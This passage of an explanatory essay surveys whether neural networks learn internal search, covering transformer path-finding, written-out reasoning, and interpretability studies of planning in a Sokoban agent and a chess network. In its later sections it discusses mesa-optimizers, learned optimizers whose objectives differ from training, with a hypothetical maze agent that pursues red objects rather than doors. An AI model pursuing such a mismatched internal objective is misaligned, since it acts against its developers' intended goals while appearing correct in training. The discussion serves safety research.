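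The analysis divides the weights of the simplified transformer into two parts. One part follows edges and computes the powers of $A$. The other uses only the number of neighbours each node has, and in effect predicts that two well-connected nodes belong to the same component. This is a good guess in a typical random graph. It fails when the graph consists of two separate groups, because every node has many neighbours but no path to half of the graph.

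The outcome of training then depends on the balance between two kinds of example. Connected nodes that are too far apart for the network's depth strengthen the shortcut, because only the shortcut can identify their connection. Disconnected nodes weaken it, because it wrongly predicts that they are connected. If the paths in training are short enough for the edge-following part to find every connection, the shortcut doesn't help and gradient descent removes it.

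This explanation suggests a remedy that changes only the training data. When Ye and colleagues removed all training graphs with distances above 9 edges, the standard two-layer transformer also learned to handle the separate chains. Training graphs can also be too shallow. A one-layer network, which can cover 3 edges, did best overall when the training graphs had distances of up to 3. With a maximum of 2, it failed on distances of 3, and with a maximum of 4, it had trouble learning the algorithm. A small share of graphs with distances beyond the network's reach did no harm.

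The two sets of results are compatible. Saparov and colleagues needed deeper searches than random graphs provide, but five doublings are still enough to cover their longest search, which was 20 steps. The proof by Ye and colleagues relies on strong assumptions, including non-negative weights and a simpler form of attention, but the experiment with standard transformers supports its main prediction. That experiment does not test size generalization, because each token is a row of the edge table and a network trained on 20 nodes has no inputs for a 21st node.

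### Larger graphs and larger models

Saparov and colleagues trained 14 eight-layer networks for each graph size, all with 236 million examples. Even with balanced data, the share of networks that learned the training task fell almost to zero as the maximum number of nodes increased.

They then kept the graphs at 31 nodes and varied the size of the network. Larger networks reached an early plateau sooner, but their size had no clear relation to the number of examples they needed to get past it. The pattern was the same when sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus" replaced the edges, and when the networks used a more modern way of encoding token positions.

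Saparov and colleagues conclude that increasing model size alone will not teach models to search robustly, though they allow that much larger models might learn to. Their evidence is too narrow to support the general conclusion, because it comes from small networks trained from random weights, mostly with a fixed limit on the number of examples. It does show that a network can fail to learn a search it is able to represent, even when practically unlimited data designed to teach that search is available.

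### Star graphs and the first step

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, found that a transformer and Mamba, a recurrent architecture, both failed at a path problem that looks trivial. The graph has several arms of equal length extending from a central start node, with the goal at the end of one arm. The network must write out the path from the centre to the goal. It could solve the problem by following the single route back from the goal, then writing that route in reverse.

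The difficulty comes from teacher forcing, which gives the network the correct earlier tokens while it learns to predict the next one. Once it has the first node of the correct arm, the network can find each later node by looking up a single edge, so it learns to follow an arm without using the goal. Only choosing the first node requires looking ahead, and predicting the later nodes no longer helps train that choice. A network that picks an arm at random and follows it would be right on 20% of graphs with five arms.

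Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried training the network to predict the entire path without seeing any correct earlier nodes, which helped in some settings. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that this method did not work consistently, but accepts the result as further evidence that teacher forcing causes the failure.

Experiments by Saparov and colleagues support this diagnosis. They trained networks to predict only the next node, which in a star is the hard first step, and the network trained on balanced graphs was nearly perfect on stars too. A transformer can therefore learn to look ahead in a star when the training target requires it. Brinkmann and colleagues' network did learn from complete paths, but in a binary tree the route can branch at several points. Looking up one edge is not enough to choose the right branch, which probably explains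 why the network had to use the goal.

### Transformers and graph networks on the same tasks

Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues compared the two architectures on GraphQA, a set of questions about small random graphs. The table shows accuracy after training on 1,000 and 100,000 examples. The large transformer was pretrained on ordinary text, then trained on only 1,000 graph examples.

| Task | Graph network | Transformer, 60 million parameters | Pre-trained transformer, 11 billion |
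|---|---|---|---|
| Node degree | 99.4% / 99.8% | 31.6% / 91.7% | 68.8% |
| Cycle check | 99.0% / 100% | 97.1% / 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Connectivity | 94.0% / 94.4% | 92.9% / 98.0% | 98.4% |
| Shortest path | 66.8% / 72.6% | 57.4% / 97.1% | 92.8% |

With 1,000 examples, the graph network beat the small transformer on all four tasks, by a wide margin on node degree. Algorithmic alignment predicts this, since counting neighbours takes a single step of message passing. With 100,000 examples, the transformer was ahead on connectivity and far ahead on shortest paths. The graph network barely improved there, so a lack of examples probably did not limit it. It may have had too few message-passing rounds or an unsuitable aggregator. The test graphs came from the same distribution as the training graphs, so the scores do not show which architecture would work on larger graphs.

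Markeeva and colleagues (2024) converted the 30 algorithms of CLRS-30 into text for *The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark*. For insertion sort, the model writes the list after each insertion and then the sorted result. The researchers trained Gemma 2B, a small language model, on all 30 tasks at selected input sizes. It did well at and between those sizes, but its accuracy dropped quickly above the largest one. Randomizing the position labels during training let it generalize only slightly further. The researchers contrast this with graph networks, which generalize on CLRS-30 to inputs four times the size of those they were trained on.

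They suspect the gap arises because a language model has to write its answer one token at a time. But CLRS-Text also counts an answer only if every element is right, while CLRS-30 gives credit for each correct pointer. To save space, the written traces also contain only the variable that becomes the final answer. For Bellman-Ford, they give the predecessors but not the distances, so the model has to recompute the distances within a forward pass or store them outside the text.

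Other researchers have tried to combine the two architectures. Relational attention (Diao and Loynd, 2023) gives a transformer a vector for every edge and updates it in each layer. It did much better on CLRS-30 than the graph networks of the time, which is consistent with the later success of networks that store a vector for each pair of nodes. *Transformers meet Neural Algorithmic Reasoners* (Bounsi et al., 2024) connects a language model to a graph network already trained on the algorithms. The text tokens can attend to the graph network's node vectors, which improved results on CLRS-Text both at the problem sizes seen in training and at larger ones. However, the system needs each problem as a graph as well as text, so someone still has to translate it.

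### What changes when the steps are written out

The depth limits above apply to a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token. A language model that writes intermediate results runs a new forward pass for every token and can read everything it has written so far. It can then follow a path of 64 edges with 64 easy lookups instead of six rounds of doubling.

*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) constructs a transformer with only one layer that finds paths in trees by writing one node per step. To get from the root to the goal, the transformer first writes the path from the goal back to the root, then writes that path in reverse. On a star graph, the same procedure would avoid the difficult first step from the center.

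Writing down intermediate answers helps even more with dynamic programs. Feng and colleagues proved in 2023 that a transformer of fixed depth can carry out a broad class of dynamic programs this way. For each new entry in the knapsack table from earlier, the model only has to look up at most two entries in the row above, add an item's value to one of them and keep the larger result. The text can also hold an answer for every pair of positions in a matrix chain, because it gets longer as the model writes. In terms of algorithmic alignment, the forward pass becomes the module, which only has to learn one step of the algorithm.

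Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky proved that a one-layer transformer of limited width must write at least $k$ intermediate steps to follow $k$ hops, whereas a deeper one needs only about $\log_2 k$ layers. Merrill and Sabharwal show that if the number of written steps grows only logarithmically with input length, the steps don't essentially increase what a transformer of fixed depth can compute. Small errors also add up over many written steps, unless the model notices and corrects them.

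Writing out steps does not always remove the need to look ahead. A model that writes only the path must still choose the right branch at every fork, and that choice depends on a search inside one forward pass. The model can instead search in the text, writing down branches that may be wrong and going back when they fail. In a star graph with five arms of ten edges each, a model that looks ahead internally writes ten nodes, while one that searches in text may write up to 50. The second model needs less depth, and a reader can see which alternatives it considered.

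Saparov and colleagues trained transformers on this kind of written exploration. The input contained a graph and the nodes that a depth-first search had visited so far, and the network had to output the next one. Three layers were enough for every graph size they tested, but the task was harder to learn on larger graphs. Larger networks learned it from fewer examples, although they used more computation in total. Larger graphs remained harder even when each step was split in two, first choosing a visited node and then one of its unvisited neighbours.

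### Writing a program and executing it

By 2026, language models could usually write a program for a textbook algorithm, so knowing an algorithm can be tested separately from carrying it out. In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested six models, each using three methods, on 40 tasks that included algorithms from CLRS-30, arithmetic and NP-hard problems.

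| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reasoning in ordinary language | 17.2% |
| Writing a program and simulating it in text | 17.4% |
| Writing the same program and running it in Python | 48.8% |

When Python ran the program, it gave the right answer in about half of all cases. In 33.1% of all cases, Python got the right answer but the model got the wrong one when it simulated the same program, so the model's simulation was correct for only about a third of the programs that worked. Writing the reasoning as code made no measurable difference unless a computer executed it, and the advantage of real execution remained large on harder problems. The main obstacle for these models was carrying out many steps without a mistake, though they also often failed to write a program that gave the right answer.

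The six models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mixtral 8x22B and Codestral. They are smaller or older models from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. The comparison between methods is more informative because the same model wrote the program in both cases. A correct answer from Python shows that the model can write a working algorithm, but not that it can execute one in text, let alone in a single forward pass.

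## When would a generic network learn to search unaided?

The transformers in the path-finding experiments trained on graphs with correct answers attached. An agent that learns a game by trial and error gets only rewards, with no examples of how to plan. Whether it might learn to plan anyway matters for AI safety. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked when training produces a mesa-optimizer, a trained network that is itself an optimizer. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it represents explicitly.

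They worry that a network might start optimizing even though its programmers never intended it to, and that its objective might differ from the one used in training. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. It could learn to look for doors or for red things, and it would score the same in training either way. In a maze where the doors are blue and other objects are red, an agent that had learned to look for red things would competently find its way to those objects instead of the doors.

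Good behaviour alone does not show that a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it doesn't search for anything. Whether a network is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, so we have to look inside it to find out.

### What makes learned search more likely

Part of the answer depends on the task. Hubinger and colleagues compare two ways to get good actions: training can tune the network's heuristics, or it can build a search that works out an action for each new situation. They measure both in bits, where one bit halves the remaining options. If training supplies $P$ bits in total, a search worth $x$ bits costs $f(x)$ of them, and there are $N$ situations that each need a different policy, then each situation gets

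$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that $P$ is 1,000 and each bit of search takes 50 bits of training, so $x$ can be at most 20. With 10 situations, heuristics alone provide 100 bits per situation and search alone provides 20. With 1,000 situations, heuristics provide only 1 bit per situation, while search still provides 20. The two are equal at 50 situations, and search provides more beyond that. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, but it explains why they expect search in varied, branching environments such as chess.

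Architecture also matters. A table that stores a separate answer for every input can never be an optimizer. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it can find a search algorithm only if partial versions of the algorithm already help. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues call this reachability in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*. They expect recurrent networks to be more likely to learn search, because these networks can express more algorithms and save intermediate results. A penalty on running time should make learned search less likely, since it favours heuristics worked out during training. They explain that a built-in planner, such as hard-coded tree search, should also make it less likely, because it leaves less for a learned search to do.

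These considerations indicate a direction but don't identify which search algorithm a particular network would learn. Algorithmic alignment might help, because it describes algorithms in terms of steps that a network's parts can learn.

### The argument from alignment

The argument that a network will learn to search has four premises:

1. Among the solutions that fit the training data, training favours those made of steps that the network's modules learn easily.
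2. The search that solves the task is a simple update, repeated many times.
3. The network can repeat the update often enough, and its connections carry information between the states that the update combines.
4. No cheaper shortcut fits the training data.

If all four premises hold, training should tend to produce the search. Bellman-Ford and value iteration satisfy the premise about a simple update. They also do well on reachability, because a network that gets the update roughly right for one or two rounds already does better on short problems. The number of steps and the connections can be checked by looking at the architecture. The premise about shortcuts is the hardest to check, because nobody can list every rule that might fit the data.

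Four predictions follow.

- In a recurrent network whose layers connect neighbouring positions, plans that spread from many places at once are likely. The layers supply both the repetition and the communication.
- In a network of fixed depth, look-ahead has a limited horizon, because each layer can extend it only so far.
- Tree search that stores choice points on a stack and returns to them is unlikely to develop inside a single pass. Storing, retrieving and resuming must all work before any of them helps. Saldyt and Kambhampati suggest that depth-first search is hard to learn partly because a network has to represent a global stack.
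- Where training problems are shallow, shortcuts win, because a rule that looks one or two steps ahead already fits nearly all the data.

### An agent that learned to plan in Sokoban

The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player cannot pull, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained agents on four-box levels using model-free reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from rewards alone and has no explicit model of what its actions do.

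Their main network has a grid of memory cells that matches the grid of the puzzle. Each layer is a convolution, so it updates every square from the 3 × 3 block around it, with the same weights everywhere. A stack of three such layers runs three times per move, and the memory carries over to the next move. Each square also receives a pooled summary of the whole board.

Guez and colleagues compared this network with others on new levels:

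| Network | Solved after 20 million training steps | After 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional recurrent network | 80% | 99% |
| Large residual network (convolutional, not recurrent) | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
| Agent with a built-in simulator (I2A) | 21% | 84% |
| Recurrent network without a grid | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | 1% | 57% |
| Value iteration network | 12% | 56% |

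The last two have a planning algorithm built into their structure and did worst in the end. The convolutional recurrent network also solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels when it ran for several steps before its first move. The recurrent network without a grid did not improve with the extra steps.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour alone. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied the activations of an agent of the same design. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from these activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Both did far better than probes that read the puzzle image instead of the network's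 memory.

The predicted arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets, and they sometimes changed when one turned out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, its plans became more accurate over the 15 extra rounds of computation.

A probe can also pick up information that the network doesn't use, so Bush and colleagues changed the plans directly. They designed levels with a short and a long route, then added the probes' directions to the network's memory to suppress the short route and encourage the long one. When they did this at the last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box along it in 80.6%. With random directions of similar size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

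Interventions were less reliable on ordinary difficult levels. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) changed the planned direction of a box, and the agent followed the change in 49.3% of cases. The rate rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions, excluded obviously losing pushes and counted a success if any direction worked. Changing the agent's own planned direction worked much less often. The plans still reached far ahead, as box movements could be predicted up to 50 steps in advance with more than 90% accuracy.

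In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the agent sometimes walks in circles before a push that it cannot undo. Each step slightly reduces its reward, but the agent's plans change 60% faster during these cycles than at other times. A recurrent network can therefore get around the limit on computation per move by delaying the move.

Later in training, extra thinking time also helped less on medium levels and more on hard ones. One explanation is that the agent learned to handle the easier levels with quick rules or faster planning, which would fit the prediction about shallow problems. Testing that prediction properly would require agents trained only on shallow levels.

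### How the plan spreads

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced the plan to particular parts of the network. The network's three layers have 96 channels in total, each a grid of numbers. In 59 of them, called path channels, a high number at a square means roughly "move this way from here", for a box or for the agent. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of solved levels by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%, so erasing path channels does more damage even when the number of channels erased is the same.

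The mechanism works as follows:

1. The first layers detect boxes, targets and the agent, and activate path channels next to them.
2. Convolution weights extend each piece of path by a square or so at a time. Some weights continue straight and weaker ones turn a corner, so the plan turns mainly when it can't go straight.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same weights pass these back along the path and erase its last few steps, which leaves room for another route.
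4. Where two directions compete at one square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one remains.

To test the last step, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes for a box. Both appeared in the channels at first, then one took over. When they removed the weights that connect the competing directions, both routes stayed active. Simpler checks on four other trained networks showed the same kinds of channels and weights.

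The result resembles value iteration, but there are important differences:

| | Value iteration | Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| What it stores | A value for each state | A preference for each direction at each square |
| Where it starts | Rewards | Targets, boxes and the agent |
| How information spreads | Backward from rewards | Backward from targets and forward from boxes |
| How it chooses | Maximum over actions | The strongest direction suppresses the others |
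| Why short routes win | Discounting or step costs | Short routes usually connect first |

The agent selects short routes in a way that is closer to breadth-first search, because it doesn't add up distances. Taufeeque and colleagues used this property to make the agent choose the longer of two paths.

The network also cannot run value iteration on the whole puzzle, because it cannot store a value for every state. A state is a complete arrangement of the boxes and the agent. Four boxes and the agent on 64 open squares allow about 38 million arrangements, while the network's 96 channels hold only 9,600 numbers on a 10 × 10 grid. The network instead plans a route for each box over the squares, and uses separate long-term channels when two routes cross the same square at different times. Alignment explains well how the routes spread, but it explains less about how the network decides which box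 goes first, which is much of what makes Sokoban hard.

These results support the prediction that plans spread in parallel through local recurrent layers. Taufeeque and colleagues call the erasing of blocked paths a form of backtracking, but it happens through negative numbers spreading through the same local weights as positive ones. The network has no stack and does not return to a stored choice point. A network can evidently recover from a dead end without the kind of memory that makes depth-first search hard to learn, so the prediction about backtracking should cover only search with a stack.

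### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each square of the board as a token and proposes a move in one pass. Jenner and colleagues chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. They counted each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the first player's second turn.

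They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered copy, then replaced the activations at one square in the original run with those from the copy. In layer 10, doing this at the square where the third move would land reduced the odds of the correct first move, on average, by as much as a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, had an average effect less than a third as large on the log-odds scale.

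One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's. Removing this single connection lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A simple probe identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it does. In positions with two promising lines, altering the squares of one line often made the network switch to the other. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves. Probes could barely detect the seventh, and Cruz concludes that this is near the limit of how far the network looks ahead.

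A limit of about seven moves fits the prediction for networks of fixed depth, but the support is weak because the network may stop well below the limit set by its depth if looking further helps in few training positions. The mechanisms also vary with the type of position. Heads that matter when the opponent captures the moved piece matter much less in other puzzles, which suggests a collection of specialized routines more than a single general search. Neither study found a stack or a full tree search.

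Learned look-ahead does not always determine the network's move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) decoded a move from the activations after every layer. In many puzzles, a middle layer gave the winning move but the final output did not. They collected 8,648 such positions and compared them with 23,601 similar ones that the network solved. Both groups showed signs of look-ahead, though changing the relevant activations had smaller effects in the unsolved ones.

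The late layers tended to replace a sacrifice or a check with a quieter, safer move. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations to counter this tendency, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way. In 97% of these puzzles, the network's own estimate of its winning chances was higher after the correct move than after the one it chose.

The premise about shortcuts therefore needs refining, because a network can learn both shortcuts and search. A heuristic that works in most training positions can override a correct search in a rare one, so evidence of an internal search is not enough to predict what a network will do.

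It is also doubtful that Leela learned to look ahead unaided. Its training targets came from tree search, so the network was rewarded for predicting in one pass the result of a long search. This may have made a learned search more useful, whereas Hubinger and colleagues expect a built-in search to make a learned one less useful. The Sokoban agent is the stronger example because it was not trained to imitate a search.

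### Is a convolutional network on a grid generic?

Guez and colleagues describe their network as general, with only the weak assumptions that come with standard components. Nothing in it specifies a goal, a value for each state or a maximum over actions. It is generic by that standard, and it learned more of its planner than an agent with a value iteration module does.

The structure of a convolutional recurrent network fits Sokoban closely. A move affects only neighbouring squares, and a convolution computes each square's new value from the squares around it. The rules are the same everywhere on the board, and the convolution applies the same weights everywhere. On a grid, the network is close to a graph network whose nodes are the squares, with edges between neighbours and the same update in every round. The designers therefore supplied a graph on which a planning algorithm could run, though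 they did not build in the algorithm itself.

The recurrent network without a grid is a fairer test of a generic architecture. It had memory and repeated computation, but it solved only 74% of levels and did not benefit from extra thinking time, as the premise about communication predicts. Residual networks are also generic in the sense that nobody designed them for planning, although they too use convolutions. Both Bush and colleagues and Taufeeque and colleagues (in 2024) report signs of internal plans in a residual network.

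Leela's network is a nonstandard transformer. Each square has its own token, and the input specifies which other squares a piece could reach from there in one move. So in both games, the network received information about which places are connected.

Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. One useful experiment would be to shuffle the squares of every Sokoban level in the same way before the network sees them. The input would contain the same information, but squares that are neighbours in the game would no longer be neighbours in the input. If a convolutional recurrent network still learned to plan about as quickly, that would be strong evidence against the argument from alignment.

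### From ranking networks to ranking algorithms

The theorem of Xu and colleagues compares networks for a given algorithm, but the argument about search depends on which algorithm training will find for a given network. The definition can be applied to this question, at least formally, by taking one network and several candidate algorithms and estimating how many examples the network would need to learn each one's hardest step.

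This doesn't settle which candidate the network learns. If a search and a shortcut agree on nearly every training input, a network could use either one to achieve the small error that the theorem guarantees on new inputs from the same distribution. To conclude that the network will learn the candidate that is easier to learn, the argument has to assume that gradient descent tends to find solutions with easy steps.

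There is some evidence for this assumption. The networks of Zhou and colleagues partly recovered the wiring of their targets, and several graph networks and transformers learned parallel algorithms more readily than sequential ones. But these results come from particular networks, and the first premise remains a conjecture.

### Matches found afterwards

An analyst who has seen the result can usually find some algorithm that fits it, as in the monster game. For the Sokoban agent, value iteration, breadth-first search and search from both ends would each match in part.

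The best reply is to test details that a loose match would not predict, as Taufeeque and colleagues did in 2025. Their account of the mechanism implies that stronger extension weights should keep longer paths stable. When they multiplied these weights by 1.4, an agent trained on 10 × 10 levels solved a 40 × 40 one. This is good evidence for their account, though it comes from only one level, and their account came from examining the network rather than from alignment theory.

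The four predictions above were made after the main experiments, so their agreement with the Sokoban results is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be.

### Scale and data

Another objection is that structure may hardly matter with enough data and a large enough network. The Sokoban table partly supports this. The convolutional recurrent network led the residual network by 66 percentage points after 20 million steps, but by only 3 after a billion. On a simpler navigation task, the value iteration network had a success rate of 80% after 1 million steps, compared with 30% for the convolutional recurrent network and 3% for a plain convolutional one. After 10 million steps, all three had success rates of at least 90%, and the convolutional recurrent network was slightly ahead of the value iteration network.

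A theory about how many examples a network needs should predict this pattern, with a well-matched structure helping most when data are scarce. Developers of the largest models have a great deal of data, so a poor match may only delay the point at which their networks learn to search, if those networks can express the search at all.

However, the residual network may have reached its similar score of 96% with more heuristics and less planning. More data also can't add layers to a fixed network. Even when trained on a practically unlimited supply of graphs, transformers often failed to learn searches they could represent.

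A network can repeat a computation without reusing the same weights. Guez and colleagues also trained a version with nine separate layers instead of three layers run three times. It learned more slowly at first but ended at 94% on medium-difficulty levels, compared with 91.5% for the three-layer version. A version with one layer run nine times did worse than either on the easier levels. Separate layers can specialize, which may be worth the extra training.

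The predictions about horizons and stacks apply only to a single forward pass. A language model that writes out its reasoning has what Hubinger and colleagues call statefulness, and may still carry out a search in the text it writes.

### Does dynamic programming count as search?

Even if a network learns to pass values from state to state, some would not call that search. A chess program generates a line of play, evaluates the final position and compares the line with others. Value iteration assigns a value to every state without ever representing a complete plan and rejecting it.

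Taufeeque and colleagues drew this distinction in 2024. They defined search as generating several partial or complete plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. They concluded, with low confidence, that the Sokoban agent did not search in this sense, because they had found no representation of each plan's value and the benefit of thinking time was unrelated to how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, examined. In 2025, after tracing how routes compete, they called the same kind of network a mesa-optimizer. They had found two routes active at once and a mechanism that selects between them, but the network's evaluation of routes is limited, since its channels do not record route length.

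Dynamic programming counts as search if search means evaluating alternative states or actions before choosing an output. In the earlier row of three states, value iteration at state B compares the value of stepping forward (0.9) with that of staying (0.81) and picks the larger. Each value reflects the best actions that could follow, so the comparison accounts for later actions without listing them.

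Whether this meets the definition by Hubinger and colleagues is harder to decide, because their definition also requires an explicit objective. Value iteration has explicit rewards, but the closest equivalent in the Sokoban network is the set of target squares where paths begin. That may be enough for the danger they describe. If a maze agent spread its plans backward from anything red, the spreading could work correctly and still lead the agent efficiently to a red object that is not a door.

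The range of possible surprises is smaller, though, because a network that passes values over the squares of a board can only find routes over those squares. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about optimizers whose objectives and search procedures generalize to the real world, and a system that can generate new kinds of plans has far more room to find an extreme one. They also say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective. For safety, it is therefore more useful to find out where a network's plans start, which alternatives it can represent and whether the plans control its actions than to decide whether to call the process "search".
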